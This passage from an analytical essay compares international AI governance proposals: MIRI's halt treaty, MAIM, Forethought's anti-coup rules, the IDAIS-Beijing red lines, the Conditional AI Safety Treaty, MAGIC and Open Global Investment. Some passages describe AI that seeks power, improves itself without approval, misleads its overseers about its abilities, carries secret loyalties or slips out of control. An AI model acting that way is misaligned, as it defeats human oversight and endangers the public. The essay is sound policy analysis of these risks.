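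### Four test cases

The table applies three of the plans to particular acts. "Silent" means the plan has no rule that settles the case. The entries for *AI-Enabled Coups* rely on its eight rules and its advice about centralised projects.

| Act | Scher and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues | *AI-Enabled Coups* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing the weights of a model with strong cyber skills | Silent: Article IV restricts training, including further training of released models, but not publication | Forbids: Section 3.2.3 opposes spreading technology that favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe | Forbids, until defenders have secured critical systems: rule on hacking ability |
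| Running a single international AGI project | Forbids, until the halt ends: Articles I and IV | Silent: Section 3.4 calls it a variant of the monopoly strategy but criticises only the American version | Permits, under strict oversight: advice on centralised projects |
| A careful state gaining a decisive advantage with an apparently aligned system | Forbids: Article I bans developing ASI "by any means" | Forbids: Section 4 treats a rival's powerful AI as a threat to survival even if the rival controls it | Silent: the rules concern power within a country |
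| Attacking a suspected secret training site | Permits, as a last resort and on credible evidence: Article XII | Permits, if the project looks like a bid for dominance: Section 4.1 | Silent: no rule covers attacks between states |

The plans contradict each other only on the international project, where one forbids what another permits. In the other three cases, the plans agree or at least one has no rule. A government could therefore combine more of the written rules than the dispute between their supporters suggests, though it would still have to deal with the side effects.

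Surprisingly, no article in MIRI's draft would stop a company from releasing the weights of an unpublished model that was good at hacking. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above the draft's training cap, and they don't think governments could stop people from using the ones with public weights. Governments could close the gap with one more clause. Scher and colleagues already suggest that the United States and China agree on standards for open weights as a preparatory step, though they have biological and similar weapons in mind.

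Whether the international project can be combined with the other proposals depends largely on who takes part. If China were a full partner, Hendrycks and colleagues' objection that rivals would sabotage the project would mostly no longer apply, although the risk of losing control would remain. Scher and colleagues could accept a cautious project once their proposed halt ends, so they disagree with the project's supporters mainly about when it should start.

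The careful state is the hardest case to judge fairly. Its leaders may be right that their system is aligned, and may intend to use their lead only to restrain reckless rivals. Both plans would still stop them, because other countries can't verify the system's alignment or the leaders' intentions. Forethought's rules would apply only to how the state governed the system. A president who alone commanded an AI army would break the rule on military command, whatever the president meant to do abroad.

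Both proposals permit an attack on the secret site, but under different procedures. Under MIRI's draft, credible information should normally lead to a surprise inspection before anyone attacks. The host country must open the site within 24 hours, and officials may search people and vehicles leaving it during that time. A government that does attack must publicly explain what it is targeting and when it will stop, and may not use the attack to seize territory or change a regime. Hendrycks and colleagues let each state decide when to act.

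MIRI's procedure works much better against small countries than against China and the United States, which run it. An inspection needs the Council's consensus, so either could block one on its own territory. If one accused the other and attacked anyway, the Council would review the attack, but the attacker could presumably veto a finding against itself.

### Whether a halt enables authoritarian rule

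A state that can track down small groups of chips, question researchers and monitor their careers could use the same powers against its critics. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the draft's central control of AI infrastructure and its tracking of researchers. They expect that penalties for forbidden research may need to be severe, and suggest in a footnote that states might consider treating a deliberate attempt to build ASI as a crime against humanity.

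They reply that the present course is far more dangerous. They expect a private company, perhaps working with government agencies, to build ASI with minimal public oversight. If the system were aligned with the few people in charge of it, they could make their power permanent. A halt would prevent this and give countries time to set up institutions that could govern ASI.

This reply assumes that somebody will align an ASI, which MIRI thinks unlikely on the present course. If MIRI is right, racing ahead would probably end in extinction instead of dictatorship. The reply is therefore most relevant to people who expect alignment to be easier, and they have less reason to want a halt. Some of them could reasonably prefer Forethought's rules, which target concentrated power directly and leave useful AI research legal.

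The two dangers also arrive at different times. A government would gain the monitoring powers within months of the halt, whereas nobody gains the power of an ASI until someone builds one. Anyone who doubts that ASI is close will give more weight to the danger from monitoring.

Scher and colleagues add that many of the powers already exist. The US government conducts extensive surveillance, including of Americans, inspects nuclear facilities, and restricts the publication of nuclear research. These examples show that a country can have such powers and remain a democracy. They are less reassuring for countries where courts and newspapers can't resist the government.

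Some details of the draft would make abuse harder. Inspectors from two rival governments would work side by side, each with a reason to expose the other's misconduct. Members must protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them asylum. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work instead of only threatening them. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs so that they would not sell their skills.

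Other details of the draft would do little to restrain a dictator. Sensitive sites, such as the data centres of armies and intelligence agencies, could receive less intrusive inspections, though a dictator would depend on those institutions. The draft also lets people keep running existing AI, and no article bars police from using it for mass surveillance. MIRI's reply is a strong argument that a halt would prevent a dictatorship built on ASI, but it doesn't show that a halt would prevent one built on the AI that governments already have.

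Adding Forethought's rules to the draft could fill part of that gap. But the halt requires China's signature, and a one-party state is unlikely to accept a ban on using AI to serve a party or entrench its officials. Including the ban in the treaty might keep out the country that is most important to restrain, so supporters would probably have to leave the ban to domestic law, where it would bind democracies and have little effect elsewhere.

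### Proposals that cover several threats

Some proposals try to address several dangers in one list. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, signed a statement at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing (IDAIS-Beijing) that named five red lines for AI. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, urged governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. It let governments choose the lines, although its organisers offered examples such as mass surveillance and AI control of nuclear weapons.

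Scholefield, Martin and Barten reviewed earlier treaty proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) and proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would let developers train advanced models until an AI safety institute, a public body that tests them, found an unacceptable risk. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), the only organisation in the world that would be allowed to develop advanced AI. Bostrom's Open Global Investment model (2025) would leave AGI to one or more companies and encourage people and governments everywhere to buy shares in them.

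| Proposal | What it forbids | Threat it covers least | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS-Beijing | AI that copies or improves itself without human approval and help, seeks undue power, substantially helps with weapons of mass destruction, carries out serious cyberattacks on its own, or misleads its overseers about these abilities | People using obedient AI to seize power | National regulators, checked by international audits |
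| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Nothing specific until governments agree on the lines | One company or state becoming dominant | Governments, by means still to be agreed |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Further development of a model that safety institutes judge unacceptably risky | Concentrated power | Member states |
| MAGIC | Advanced AI development outside the consortium | Abuse of power by the consortium | Member states |
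| Open Global Investment | Little beyond what the host government bans, though it discourages the seizure of investors' shares | Loss of control | The host government and its courts |

The red lines from Beijing cover misalignment and misuse quite well, but they mostly restrict what AI systems do. An AI that seeks power for itself breaks them, but one that obediently helps a president rig an election may not, because the power goes to the president. Some of the Global Call's examples concern how people use AI, so a treaty based on them could restrict a government that used it to spy on everyone, but could still allow a single company to own all the advanced AI.

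The Conditional AI Safety Treaty depends on tests that don't yet work well enough. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes to a question's wording can greatly affect a model's score. They also cite Britain's AI Security Institute as saying that tests can't currently certify a system as safe. Institutes may be able to examine the most sensitive models only in their own countries, so other members would have to trust their results. A government that wanted its leading company to keep going could press its institute to approve the model. China had no official national institute at the time of the review, though five Chinese organisations did similar work between them.

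The treaty also leaves enforcement to the states that are racing. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international body carry out inspections to reduce suspicion, but each state would still be responsible for pausing projects on its own territory. They exclude what they call systemic risks, such as unemployment and global inequality, because the proposals they reviewed don't directly apply to those risks. The treaty therefore does nothing to prevent gradual disempowerment, and little to prevent a coup by someone whose AI passes every test.

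MAGIC would end the race between companies by putting the most advanced work in one organisation. It would also create the sort of project that worries Forethought, though with several governments in charge. How dangerous the consortium could become depends partly on whether it faces a limit of its own, since a ceiling would restrict its monopoly to a limited range of systems and without one it could build an ASI itself. Scholefield and colleagues describe a similar design by Tolga Bilge, in which only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could train models above 10²³ FLOP, and even it could not exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵. Another design, by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others, would give an international laboratory the work above a "tolerable" level of risk and ban anything "unacceptable" until adequate safeguards existed.

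Scholefield and colleagues would not exempt an international laboratory, so their treaty could pause it as it could any company. International ownership may satisfy someone who mainly fears a race, but not someone who fears the AI itself, because a misaligned system is no safer when several governments own it.

Open Global Investment takes the opposite approach to MAGIC by accepting private development and trying to give outsiders a share of the gains. Under the strike condition, foreign governments would have less reason to attack the company because their countries' shareholders would lose less if it succeeded. In the earlier example, a rival expected to lose 80 if the leader gained a decisive advantage, and to lose 7 by launching a cyberattack that made this advantage 20 percentage points less likely. The attack stops being worthwhile once the loss from the leader's advantage falls below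 35 (7 ÷ 0.20), so the shares would have to offset more than half of that loss.

Shareholders would depend on the host government not to confiscate their shares, which it might do once it had an AI that made it immune to retaliation. Bostrom wants to make this less likely, but shares have the same commitment problem as promises. Shares also can't restore a foreign country's independence. And they would be worthless if the company lost control of its AI, so the model still needs a separate rule against unsafe development.

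### Prohibitions with wide support

The proposals overlap most on four rules: AI should not help anyone make weapons of mass destruction, it should not improve itself without supervision, it should be protected from theft, and nobody should train a very advanced model in secret. It is easy to agree on rules this general, but harder to agree on how to apply each one.

The rule about weapons raises the problem of who has to prove what. Scholefield and colleagues contrast Luca Righetti's view with that of Miotti and Akash Wasil. Righetti recommends tests, such as a randomised trial with non-experts, that would clearly show policymakers that a model was dangerous enough to justify a pause. Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide evidence that their model is safe. The biology trial by Hong and colleagues was inconclusive, so a regulator who needed proof of danger would have to permit the models,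 while one who needed proof of safety would have to forbid them.

The supporters also disagree about who the rule should apply to. The scientists in Beijing wrote of actors in general, which would include governments. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep such help from terrorists and small pariah states. Countries with nuclear weapons would find the narrower rule much easier to sign, and they might use AI to design better warheads without breaking it.

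Suppose AI systems do 95 per cent of a company's research into better AI, while a few employees choose the goals and approve each new model. The company arguably satisfies the Beijing statement, which requires human approval and assistance. It may also fall short of the full automation that would trigger sabotage under MAIM, though a nervous rival could easily think otherwise. Forethought would ask whether outsiders could detect secret loyalties in the resulting models. Scher and colleagues would have stopped the company much earlier, because its research makes general-purpose AI more capable. Supporters of all four proposals could sign a treaty that banned only "unsupervised" self-improvement and still disagree about whether it allowed this company's research.

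Protecting weights from theft is equally popular in general, but support for specific defences depends on which thieves they must stop. Everyone would accept defences against a terrorist group. A company that feared Chinese spies would also welcome defences strong enough to stop a superpower, but these would weaken MAIM. Forethought also wants protection against insiders, including the chief executive, who would normally decide who has access. An agreement on minimum security against criminals and terrorists is therefore realistic, but an agreement on maximum security is not.

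The rule against secret training is the easiest to keep in a combined list. The Beijing statement calls for developers to register large training runs with their governments, Scholefield and colleagues would make cloud companies report how much computing their customers use, and MAIM works better if rivals can see what they might otherwise attack. Forethought wants outsiders to know what companies' systems can do. The parties would argue about how large a run must be before the rule applies, but they can settle that by bargaining, and each would prefer a poorly chosen threshold to none.

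They would still have to decide who receives the reports. Reports that went only to the developer's government would not reassure foreign rivals, and a president planning a coup could keep them from the legislature. Scher and colleagues suggest an intermediate step in which the United States and China confidentially exchange the purpose, abilities and location of important systems, but not their weights or algorithms. Giving the same reports to each country's legislature would also help guard against a coup. But a rival could use the reports to choose targets, and in Armstrong's model, developers may take greater risks when they learn how close their competitors are.
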